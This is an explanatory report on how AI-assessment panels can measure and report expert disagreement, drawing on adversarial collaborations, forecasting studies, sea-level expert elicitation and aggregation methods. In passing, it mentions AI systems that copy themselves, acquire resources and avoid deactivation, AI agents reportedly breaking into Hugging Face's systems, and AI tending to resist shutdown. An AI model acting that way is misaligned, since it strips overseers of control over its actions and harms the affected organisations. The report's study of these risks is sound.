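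In the first experiment, all three phrases produced the effect, including "who are", for which both men had predicted none. Hertwig suggested repeating the test without the extra item, a question about high school teachers. This time his two phrases removed the effect. Kahneman suspected that people reason more carefully about a single item but judge by resemblance when they compare several. He asked for a test with five extra items, and the effect returned for "and are".

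The two men still disagreed about the explanation when they published. But they had found that whether Hertwig's wording removed the mistake depended on what else was on the form, which had not been part of their original argument. A writer could then report when the wording removed the mistake, rather than only that experts disagreed about whether it did.

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study 20 years later in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. According to a database of replications, FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, they found the effect for Linda and no support for the idea that an ambiguous "and" explains it. They found no effect for a second character, James, and the database lists the overall outcome as mixed.

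### When the agreed test is beside the point

Kahneman and Hertwig were at least arguing about the same experiment. It is harder to agree on a test when two theories are about different things, as the Cogitate Consortium found when it tested two theories of consciousness. Supporters of integrated information theory think consciousness depends on how tightly the parts of a system work together, and they expect its basis to be mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory think people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the front of the brain plays a large part in this.

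Both camps approved predictions in advance, and the consortium recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. The results appeared in *Nature* in 2025. The researchers did not find the sustained synchrony at the back of the brain that supporters of integrated information theory had predicted. They also mostly failed to find the burst of activity that workspace theorists expected when an image disappeared. Neither theory's leading supporters gave it up. In 2023, after the consortium presented early results, 124 researchers had already signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. One of their complaints was that the experiments tested particular theorists' predictions, which did not follow from the theory's core ideas.

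In *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) explain how a carefully designed project can run into this problem. They belong to a similar collaboration on three theories, including integrated information theory. Every theory has to make a prediction about each experiment, so the researchers may settle for a test that all sides accept but that is peripheral to what they believe.

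In their own experiment, a moving pattern makes a stationary target vanish from a person's awareness. In one condition, people move their eyes to where the target was. In the other, they keep their eyes still while the researchers shift the image so that the eye receives the same input. Supporters of active inference, who think that what a person sees changes only when the person actively looks or attends, confidently predict that the target will reappear sooner in the first condition. The other two camps predict either the same result or no difference, but less confidently, because their theories do not depend on the outcome. If the target takes just as long to reappear in both conditions, that would count heavily against active inference, but if it reappears sooner in the first, that would count only slightly against the other two theories.

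As a remedy, Robinson and colleagues propose running several experiments, each central to one theory, and weighting every result by the confidence each side stated beforehand. An AI panel can do much the same by asking each camp which evidence matters most to it, and how much, before looking for one question that suits everybody.

### Do opponents change their minds?

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. They contacted 87 researchers from 18 projects, and 29 from 13 projects replied. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated", often because the study had shown when each side's theory held. One arbiter thought both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand.

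Most respondents found the work harder than an ordinary project, mainly because the two sides argued at length about methods before they started. Even so, when asked about conflict, respondents most often said there had been none, and most of the conflict they did report was minor. This may be partly because the arbiters paused heated meetings and, in some cases, negotiated with the two sides in separate email threads. All but two of the 29 respondents said they would do it again, although nine of them would want the right opponent or question.

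Everyone who replied had finished a collaboration or nearly finished one, so the answers leave out people who abandoned theirs. Even among the 87, the share who saw beliefs change could be anywhere from about 11%, if none of the 58 who did not answer saw a change, to about 78%, if all of them did. Researchers who expect to lose may also refuse to collaborate.

People may not be good judges of their own open-mindedness either. No respondent said the results had favoured the opponent's view, while five complained that their opponent had not changed their views enough. Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark also promote the method, though they acknowledge the limits of their sample. A panel chair could reasonably infer from the survey that opponents can work together without much fighting, but it is much weaker evidence that they will agree.

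### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Tetlock and other researchers also tried the method on AI risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting tournament that he and others had run in 2022. Specialists were more worried about AI than "superforecasters", generalists with unusually good forecasting records. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much. Some readers thought the two groups had not engaged with each other properly, so the researchers ran a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports the results.

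The team recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts), who had all put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The other 11, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the team expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds.

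The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population or economy tiny for at least a million years. During the collaboration, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which left the concerned group's median more than 150 times higher.

Argument caused only part of this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because officials and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release. Five sceptics raised their estimates because they had changed their minds, and four lowered theirs.

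A report should not quote 0.12% and 20% as the range of expert opinion. The team chose participants because they disagreed, so the numbers show how far apart two camps can stay, not how many experts are in each. Counting experts, or combining their estimates by a rule, is a separate task.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: the groups had not understood each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they had different outlooks on the world in general.

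The researchers found moderate evidence against the first explanation, misunderstanding. At the end, they asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and the two groups produced similar lists. Both knew, for instance, that sceptics think it would be very hard to kill everyone, and that concerned people think nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably do what humans want. The lists did not match completely, as no sceptic mentioned one concerned participant's argument that survival would also require many things to go right. Still, people who can state each other's arguments this well are unlikely to be 20 points apart because of a misunderstanding.

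### Working through a crux

If the groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, a few well-chosen events would bring their views closer together. The researchers therefore looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change a participant's view of the main issue. Good cruxes are hard to find, as an example with invented numbers shows.

A concerned expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, and a sceptic puts it at 0.12%. They agree to watch for some event, perhaps an AI system copying itself onto other computers without permission. The concerned expert gives the event a 50% chance, and would move to 25% if it happened and 15% if it didn't. The sceptic gives it a 10% chance, and would move to 0.3% if it happened and 0.1% if it didn't. Both experts are consistent, since 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 15 = 20 and 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.12.

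They are now 19.9 points apart. If the event happens, the gap will grow to 24.7 points, and if it doesn't, the gap will shrink to 14.9. The average of these depends on who is estimating the chance of the event:

- By the concerned expert's estimate, the expected gap is 0.5 × 24.7 + 0.5 × 14.9 = 19.8 points.
- By the sceptic's estimate, it is 0.1 × 24.7 + 0.9 × 14.9 = 15.9 points.

So the concerned expert expects the event to close almost none of the gap, while the sceptic expects it to close a fifth. This is because each expects their own view to stay the same on average. (If the sceptic expected to end up more worried, the sceptic should be more worried already.) Each therefore expects any narrowing to come from the other person. A writer who says only that a future test "could narrow the disagreement" leaves this out, and would do better to give both sides' probabilities for the result.

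A crux is much better when the two sides agree on what the event would mean and disagree only about whether it will happen. In an imaginary case from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% after explosive economic growth caused by AI, and less than 1% without it. They differ because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they find out whether it happens, nearly all their disagreement will disappear.

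### The cruxes they found

Real participants did not behave like Alice and Bob. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. The table shows the median answers to some of these questions. Each median may come from a different person, so the numbers in a row need not be consistent with each other.

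| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate: if it happens / if not | Sceptics' risk estimate: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
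| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| AI solves novel maths problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Answering the evaluator question, which named the testing organisation METR or a similar group, would be expected to narrow the disagreement most. For the pair of participants in the middle of the ranking, it would cut the expected gap by about 5%, from 22.7 points to about 21.5. Most of that reduction would come from the case where the evaluator did not find these abilities, because the concerned participant would then become slightly less concerned. If the evaluator did find them, the gap would widen to about 30 points.

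The concerned participants disagreed about whether such a finding should make them more worried or less. Some thought it would mean dangerous AI was closer, while others would be reassured that testers had caught the problem in time.

Each group would be swayed most by experts on its own side changing their minds. Most of the concerned group would become much less worried if the named alignment researchers did, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their view at all. So if a panel has one camp's favourite experts rule on a dispute, it should not expect the other camp to accept the ruling.

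The participants also disagreed about what rapid economic growth would imply about AI risk. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance of a year of global growth above 15% before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference, so seeing that growth would not settle whether AI was dangerous.

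Some questions failed because of their wording. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and resist shutdown. Yet a question about published demonstrations of this behavior scored zero for the median member of each group. One participant thought such demonstrations were too easy to produce. Another said the answer depended so heavily on who was judging that the forecast was "essentially meaningless".

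Better questions might exist, but two things limit how much any question could narrow the disagreement. The year 2030 is a long way from 2100, and someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that raises it to 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, adds that if a single question could resolve most of a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already. Panels that don't have eight weeks could use interviews to find candidate questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Conditional Trees*, collected 75 this way from 21 AI experts and three superforecasters.

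Most of the 2030 questions were still open in late 2026, but the maths question appears to have been answered. AI systems solved several famous open problems that year, which both groups had thought unlikely by 2030. Based on their 2023 forecasts, this should hardly change either group's view of the risk. The evaluator question is harder to judge. The sceptics might well find it worrying that AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026. But people stopped the agents, and the question requires an evaluator to conclude that AI can do all three things in the wild. One sceptic had already warned that AI might meet the conditions "only barely". A panel that wants to use a crux to settle a disagreement should agree beforehand on what would count as a borderline case.

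### Different timetables and different starting points

The long-run forecasts explained more of the gap. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics said that some important tasks would still need people, that machines would take longer to master physical work, and that society might choose not to use the most powerful systems.

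The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a severe drop in human well-being. The concerned group gave these a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. The groups disagreed mainly about when these outcomes would happen.

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
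| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

This agreement should not be overstated, because nobody has a record of forecasting 1,000 years ahead, and many participants said that their long-run numbers were very uncertain. The totals also combine different outcomes, and the groups still disagreed sharply about extinction. But the table shows how much the choice of question matters. If a panel asks only about extinction by 2100, one group will seem to think AI is almost harmless, which its members don't believe. One of them said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

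More general differences lay behind the timetables. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as humans did on most continents. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

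This last difference may not be one of temperament. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because there are no past examples. To find out whether temperament is the cause, researchers would have to check whether the same people trust long arguments on other subjects. People who disagree about what kind of argument to trust may still disagree after seeing more data on AI. A report can state this and describe which kind of evidence each side finds convincing.

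### A joint text by opponents

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an article written jointly by two groups who disagree about the future of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses humans. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

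The piece grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where some of the contributors spent two days looking for near-term disagreements they felt strongly about and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, who belonged to neither team, wrote a first draft from conversations with the others, and they rewrote it until everyone thought it represented their views.

The article lists 11 points of agreement, and under many of them the authors explain where they still disagree. They all think, for instance, that nobody has yet solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, and that developers should have other safeguards. But Narayanan and Kapoor think those safeguards will help manage AI's effects, while the *AI 2027* authors expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The authors also agree that AI will soon match experts on most existing tests, but disagree about how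 much those results show about AI's ability to do real work.

All five authors expected that "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* camp says it agrees "only barely" and gives its members' median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Without those dates, a reader could easily think that both camps considered such AI a long way off.

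Opponents can agree and still be wrong if they share a blind spot, as the ozone researchers did. The authors also agreed that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, and the mathematical results of 2026 already make that forecast look too cautious. A report should therefore date its points of agreement and check them again in the next edition.

People who disagree about the facts can sometimes agree on what to do. The joint article supports independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government. Some proposals for common ground are much broader. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that, to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way for people to live alongside it and keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to make that possible. Few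 people would object to either aim, so a panel that adopted them would still have to ask its members which policies they would support or oppose as a result.

The joint article gives report writers a method they can copy without running an experiment. Someone outside the dispute talks to both camps and drafts the points they seem to share. The disputants then correct the draft, define the terms they have been using differently, and add a sentence under each point saying where their agreement stops. The joint article also mentions work in progress on measurements that would show early which of the two futures it describes was arriving. A panel could do the same for each dispute it reports by naming an observation, a date and what each side expects to see.

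## Measuring the spread of expert judgement

Once a panel knows what its members disagree about, it has to measure how far apart they are and how many hold each view. It can do this with a careful set of questions, as long as it doesn't combine the answers into a single number.

### What to ask, and in what order

Small changes in a question can change the answers a lot. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median AI specialist in its 2022 tournament on existential risk gave a 3% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The median was 12% for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before then. If a report quoted one of these figures as the risk of "catastrophe", readers who had the other definition in mind would misjudge the median estimate by a factor of four.

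A single best guess for a quantity such as sea-level rise does not show how certain the expert is. An expert who answers "50 cm" may be nearly certain or may think that anything from 10 cm to 2 m is possible. Panels therefore usually ask for three figures: a low one that the expert thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle one equally likely to be too high or too low, and a high one with a 5% chance of being too low.

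A survey of experts should ask about values separately from predictions, because two economists may agree about how a universal basic income would affect employment and still disagree about whether to introduce one. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people how each of six policies would affect growth and employment, and then whether they supported it.

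The members should first agree on what the question means, then write down their estimates privately, and only then see everyone's answers, discuss the reasons and revise privately. This order matters because experts, like policymakers, can anchor on a number, for instance if the chair mentions 10% at the start. It's worth keeping the estimates from both rounds to see whether they moved closer together. If they did, but nobody can name the argument that changed their minds, the members may have deferred to someone.

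### Giving more weight to experts who know how much they know

Structured expert judgement is a formal procedure for collecting experts' numerical estimates and combining them by a stated rule. The version developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke weights experts by how well they answer test questions. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019), which Cooke co-wrote, applied this method to the part of the sea-level forecast that had caused the dispute over the IPCC's 2007 report.

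The organisers looked for people who had recently done research on ice sheets, tried to balance age, gender and specialism, and avoided inviting several people from one research group. Twenty-two experts took part in 2018, 13 at a two-day workshop in Washington and nine at another near London. Nine more were invited but could not or did not want to come.

At each workshop, the experts discussed the questions and then answered alone. For Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, they estimated how much snow would build up, how much ice would melt and run off, and how much ice would flow into the sea. They gave low, middle and high figures for 2 °C and 5 °C of warming at four dates up to 2300. The next day they saw provisional combined results and could revise their answers, but few did. Despite the discussion, one expert understood the three processes differently from the questionnaire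 and another misread the baseline, so the organisers had to exclude their estimates.

The experts also answered 16 test questions about their field whose true answers the organisers could look up. An earlier study of this kind asked how much mass Iceland's main ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–10. If an expert is well calibrated, about 14 of the 16 true answers will fall between their low and high figures, and about half of the 16 will fall above their middle figure. An expert whose ranges contain only eight of the true answers is overconfident. Cooke's accuracy score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, do as badly as the expert being scored.

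Anyone can include the true answer by giving an enormous range, so a second score rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores. In practice, accuracy affects the weight far more than narrowness does. In this study, the accuracy scores varied by seven orders of magnitude, and the narrowness scores by less than a factor of three.

Only eight of the 22 experts received any weight, six from the American workshop and two from the European one. The cutoff that gave the best combined score would have left two experts. Bamber and his colleagues chose a looser cutoff so that both workshops would be represented. Even this rather mechanical procedure therefore involved a judgement about whose views should count.

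The table shows how much the eight experts, combined, expected the ice sheets to add to sea level.

| Warming and date | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C, by 2100 | 3 cm | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5 °C, by 2100 | 7 cm | 51 cm | 178 cm |
| 2 °C, by 2200 | 5 cm | 72 cm | 231 cm |
| 5 °C, by 2200 | 5 cm | 130 cm | 750 cm |

After adding the expansion of warming water, glaciers and other sources, the researchers got a median total sea-level rise of 111 cm by 2100 with 5 °C of warming, and a 5% chance of more than 238 cm. They had also asked how likely extreme ice losses were to happen together, for instance in West and East Antarctica, and allowing for this raised the estimates by about 15%. An AI panel that adds up several risks should ask the same question, because one cause, such as a sudden jump in capabilities, could make several of them worse at once.

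Experts had become less certain since a similar exercise in 2012, which gave a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm by 2100 for 3.5 °C of warming. The closest 2018 figures are −5 to 73 cm for 2 °C and −1 to 170 cm for 5 °C. The 2018 range was slightly wider even at 2 °C, although the comparison is rough because the two exercises asked different questions. Bamber and colleagues think uncertainty probably grew because glaciologists had found new processes that might speed up the loss of ice.

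The researchers also counted the experts' opinions on what caused recent ice loss. Eighteen of the 22 attributed Greenland's faster loss largely or entirely to outside influences such as a warming climate. For West Antarctica, seven put more weight on outside influences, seven thought natural variability was largely responsible, and eight weighted the two equally. Readers can see from these counts that the experts mostly agreed about Greenland but were divided about West Antarctica, which they couldn't learn from the combined range.

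### Would performance weights work for AI?

An AI panel could copy the private answers and the three-part estimates immediately. Weighting the experts would be harder, because the panel would need test questions whose answers will soon be known, such as how the next models will score on a benchmark. An expert who does well on those questions may be no better than anyone else at judging the risk of loss of control in 2050.

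The 2022 tournament shows how much the choice of test could change the estimate. Nobody could check forecasts for 2100, so the organisers scored people on how well they predicted other participants' forecasts. The top-scoring fifth of AI specialists, a group of five, gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% among all the AI specialists. Relying on those five would have cut the estimate by more than 90%, based on a skill that may have little to do with being right about AI.

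Bamber and his colleagues report that performance weighting has beaten equal weighting in tests across many expert panels. Cooke developed the method and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the tests used questions with known answers. An AI panel could reasonably try the method if it printed the equally weighted estimates next to the performance-weighted ones.

### Describing the range of defensible views

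Earthquake risk assessments for American nuclear sites use a procedure that doesn't score the experts. In the 1980s, two large studies of sites in the central and eastern United States produced significantly different results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and an industry research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which worked out how such studies should use experts. The NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* contains the current version of the procedure.

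A study that follows the guidelines has to describe the centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations. The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its upper and lower limits. Experts who favour a particular model act as proponents and defend it at a workshop against people who favour others. A separate team, which must be impartial, evaluates all the data and models. It then builds the distribution by giving each model it accepts a weight and explaining why, rather than by taking a vote. Independent reviewers follow the work throughout and must confirm in writing that the team considered the relevant views.

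On the invented panel that split 12 to 5 to 3 over monitoring AI agents, some of the twelve pessimists and the five optimists could argue their cases as proponents. The three who think the evidence supports neither view would be well suited to the evaluating team, but they would also need colleagues who could challenge them.

The NRC tells teams to leave out an idea they consider indefensible and explain why, rather than give it a small weight just to look inclusive. But it also warns that distributions tend to be too narrow, because people underestimate their uncertainty and because published models may not cover everything that could happen. So a team may need to build new models as well as reject old ones.

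If early calculations showed how strong the shaking might be, the experts could anchor on a familiar figure, or on one that the plant's design can already withstand. The NRC therefore suggests showing early results only relative to a base case. It also advises teams not to write up their preliminary models in detail, because people become reluctant to change something they have spent weeks documenting.

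The NRC acknowledges that no calculation can prove a team has captured the full range of defensible views, so readers have to trust the process and the reviewers. This is a bigger problem for AI, because experts disagree about which views are defensible. Some would dismiss a 20% risk of catastrophe as speculation, while others would consider 0.12% complacent. An AI panel that used this procedure would need reviewers from both groups, and it should publish its reasons for every view it left out.

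### What happens when two camps are averaged

Cooke's method and the seismic procedure both produce a combined distribution, which is most useful when experts' estimates overlap. It is much less useful for the two groups in the eight-week project on AI risk, whose median estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%.

The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832. Multiplying 4 by 832 and taking the square root gives about 58, so the combined odds are about 1 to 58, or a probability of about 1.7%.

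If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 5%, the average would justify it but the geometric mean would not. The same estimates from the two camps therefore lead to different decisions depending on the formula.

The average is much less sensitive than the geometric method to changes in the sceptics' estimate. If the sceptics lowered their estimate a hundredfold, from 0.12% to 0.0012%, the average would still be about 10%, but the geometric method would give 0.17% instead of 1.7%. An official who thinks the two camps are equally likely to be right could reasonably use 10% for a decision. But that would be the official's own view of the risk, and a report shouldn't present it as what the experts believe.

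The result also depends on how many people from each camp are on the panel. The table shows a panel of 21 in which every concerned member says 20% and every sceptic says 0.12%.

| Concerned members / sceptics | Average | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 / 5 | 15% | 6.6% | 20% |
| 11 / 10 | 11% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 10 / 11 | 10% | 1.5% | 0.12% |
| 5 / 16 | 5% | 0.4% | 0.12% |

Report writers often prefer the median because a few extreme answers hardly affect it, but when a panel is split almost evenly, the median depends on which camp has one more member. In a panel of 21, replacing one concerned member with a sceptic can move it from 20% to 0.12%. The panel should plot all 21 estimates so readers can see two clusters with nobody between them.

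Averaging ranges can be even more misleading. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that the sea will rise by 10 to 20 cm, and another is 90% sure that it will rise by 90 to 100 cm. Averaging their low and high figures separately gives 50 to 60 cm, a range that looks precise but that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their full probability distributions instead gives one hump near 15 cm and another near 95 cm. Bamber and his colleagues averaged distributions for this reason.

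Karger and colleagues used both methods in their study of AI and the economy. For their main forecasts, they took separate medians of everyone's low, middle and high figures, citing evidence that this may be more accurate. To show disagreement, they pooled the full distributions. A panel can do the same if it tells readers what each chart is for.

### Which step of the forecast divides the experts?

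A chart with two clusters of forecasts shows that experts disagree about the outcome, but it doesn't show why. Variance decomposition can help by splitting the spread of forecasts into parts that come from disagreement on different questions.

Suppose that AI progress will be either slow or rapid, with equal probability, and that a panel forecasts economic growth in each case. If progress is slow, half the experts expect growth of 1% and half expect 3%. If it is rapid, half expect 1% and half expect 7%. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures the spread:

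- Within the slow scenario, the mean is 2% and the variance is 1. Within the rapid scenario, the mean is 4% and the variance is 9. The average variance within scenarios is 5.
- Between the scenarios, the means of 2% and 4% have a variance of 1.
- The total variance is 5 + 1 = 6.

Five-sixths of the spread in the experts' growth forecasts lies within the scenarios for AI progress. If these experts knew how fast AI would advance, most of their disagreement about growth would probably remain, because it concerns how AI affects the economy.

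Karger and his colleagues collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They described three scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Respondents gave each scenario a probability and forecast the economy both overall and under each scenario.

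On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Their overall forecasts looked like a consensus, with a median of 2.5% annual growth around both 2030 and 2050, but their forecasts for the rapid scenario were much more spread out. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

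In 2025, labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6%. For 2050, the median economist forecast 59.2% in the slow scenario and 55.0% in the rapid one, a difference of about four points. Within the rapid scenario alone, the pooled forecasts ranged from about 45% to 65%, even after excluding the lowest and highest tenths. Some of that 20-point range is each economist's own uncertainty, so it overstates how much they disagree with one another.

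The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the study in its preliminary report. According to a footnote, the vast majority of the disagreement lies within scenarios, and the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI, "not whether AI advances". The last claim goes too far, because the middle half of the AI experts gave the slow scenario probabilities ranging from 16.5% to 60%. They clearly disagree about whether AI will advance, though this explains less of the disagreement about the economy than disagreement within scenarios does.

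The UN Panel also describes 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy turns labour and capital into output. In the study, 1.2% is the economists' forecast for productivity growth from all causes, and productivity was already growing at about 1% a year. A report that cites a forecast should also state the question the experts were asked.

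The decomposition depends on how the researchers defined the scenarios. Two economists who both imagine "rapid" progress may have different machines in mind, and their forecasts will then seem to differ only about economics. Still, the two camps in the eight-week project were similarly divided over what very capable AI would lead to. An official who waits to see how capable AI becomes may therefore find the experts still divided afterwards. Studies of how companies and workers respond to AI would be more likely than waiting to narrow the economic dispute.

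### Who counts as an expert?

All of these methods start from a list of people, and the results depend on who is on it. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, about an eighth of the AI specialists' figure. The specialists know the subject, and the superforecasters have good forecasting records, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. Neither qualification proves that someone can forecast AI decades ahead.

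In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning, and looked at what they had studied. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other saw future AI as an agent that may resist control. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. A report that quoted only the first figure could give a very different impression of the respondents from one that quoted only the second.

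Many respondents did not know the basic ideas of AI safety research. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the term. This is the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas, and Field suggests that researchers should explain them better.

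Ignorance may explain part of the lack of concern, but the survey can't show how much, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and those who find the arguments weak may stop reading early. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. They also knew less than other respondents about some standard machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could disqualify them instead by testing knowledge of those concepts.

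The average also depends on the mix of professions in the sample. In Field's sample, academics averaged 3.27 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and safety researchers averaged 1.57. The whole sample averaged 3.13, which leans slightly towards agreement. With the same group averages, a panel of equal numbers of academics and safety researchers would average 2.42, which leans towards disagreement. Field's sample had at most ten safety researchers, so their average is uncertain.

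Most people who receive a survey also ignore it. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Karger and his colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, or 3%, finished a survey that took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for experience and region, but weighting can't correct for people who didn't respond because they thought the subject was overblown or too obvious to need a survey. In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute calls the sample 69 "leading economists", although only two came from the group the researchers had classed as well known.

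A panel can let readers see these problems, even though it can't remove them. It should decide which kinds of expertise it wants before it sees anyone's answers, invite people by a published rule, and report how many refused. It should also report the median and spread for each group separately, because Karger and his colleagues found more disagreement within their groups than between them.

Even a large survey goes out of date. One published in 2024 covered 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047, but it recorded their views at only one moment. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which started in 2025, surveys computer scientists, economists, and people in AI companies and policy research every month for three years. An assessment body that reports every year could keep a similar panel and ask the same people the same questions before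 each edition. Readers could then tell whether a difference between editions came from experts changing their minds or from the body consulting different experts.

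## Choosing the written form: calibrated terms, alternative interpretations, minority statements and votes

An official reading about a split on an expert panel would want to know how many members dissent, who they are, why they disagree, and what would change their minds. Assessment bodies have several standard ways to report a disputed finding, but most leave out at least two of these facts.

### Words with fixed probabilities

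Calibrated language is a fixed vocabulary in which each likelihood or confidence term has a published meaning. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the best-known version in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, and the IPCC kept it for the sixth report. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, presents the IPCC's likelihood scale alongside those of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and NATO.

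| Term | IPCC | EFSA | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (EFSA: almost certain) | 99–100% | 99–100% | no term |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | 95–99% | no term |
| Very likely (NATO: highly likely) | 90–100% | 90–95% | over 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 66–90% | 60–90% |
| About as likely as not (NATO: even chance) | 33–66% | 33–66% | 40–60% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–33% | 10–40% |
| Very unlikely (NATO: highly unlikely) | 0–10% | 5–10% | under 10% |
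| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | 1–5% | no term |
| Exceptionally unlikely (EFSA: almost impossible) | 0–1% | 0–1% | no term |

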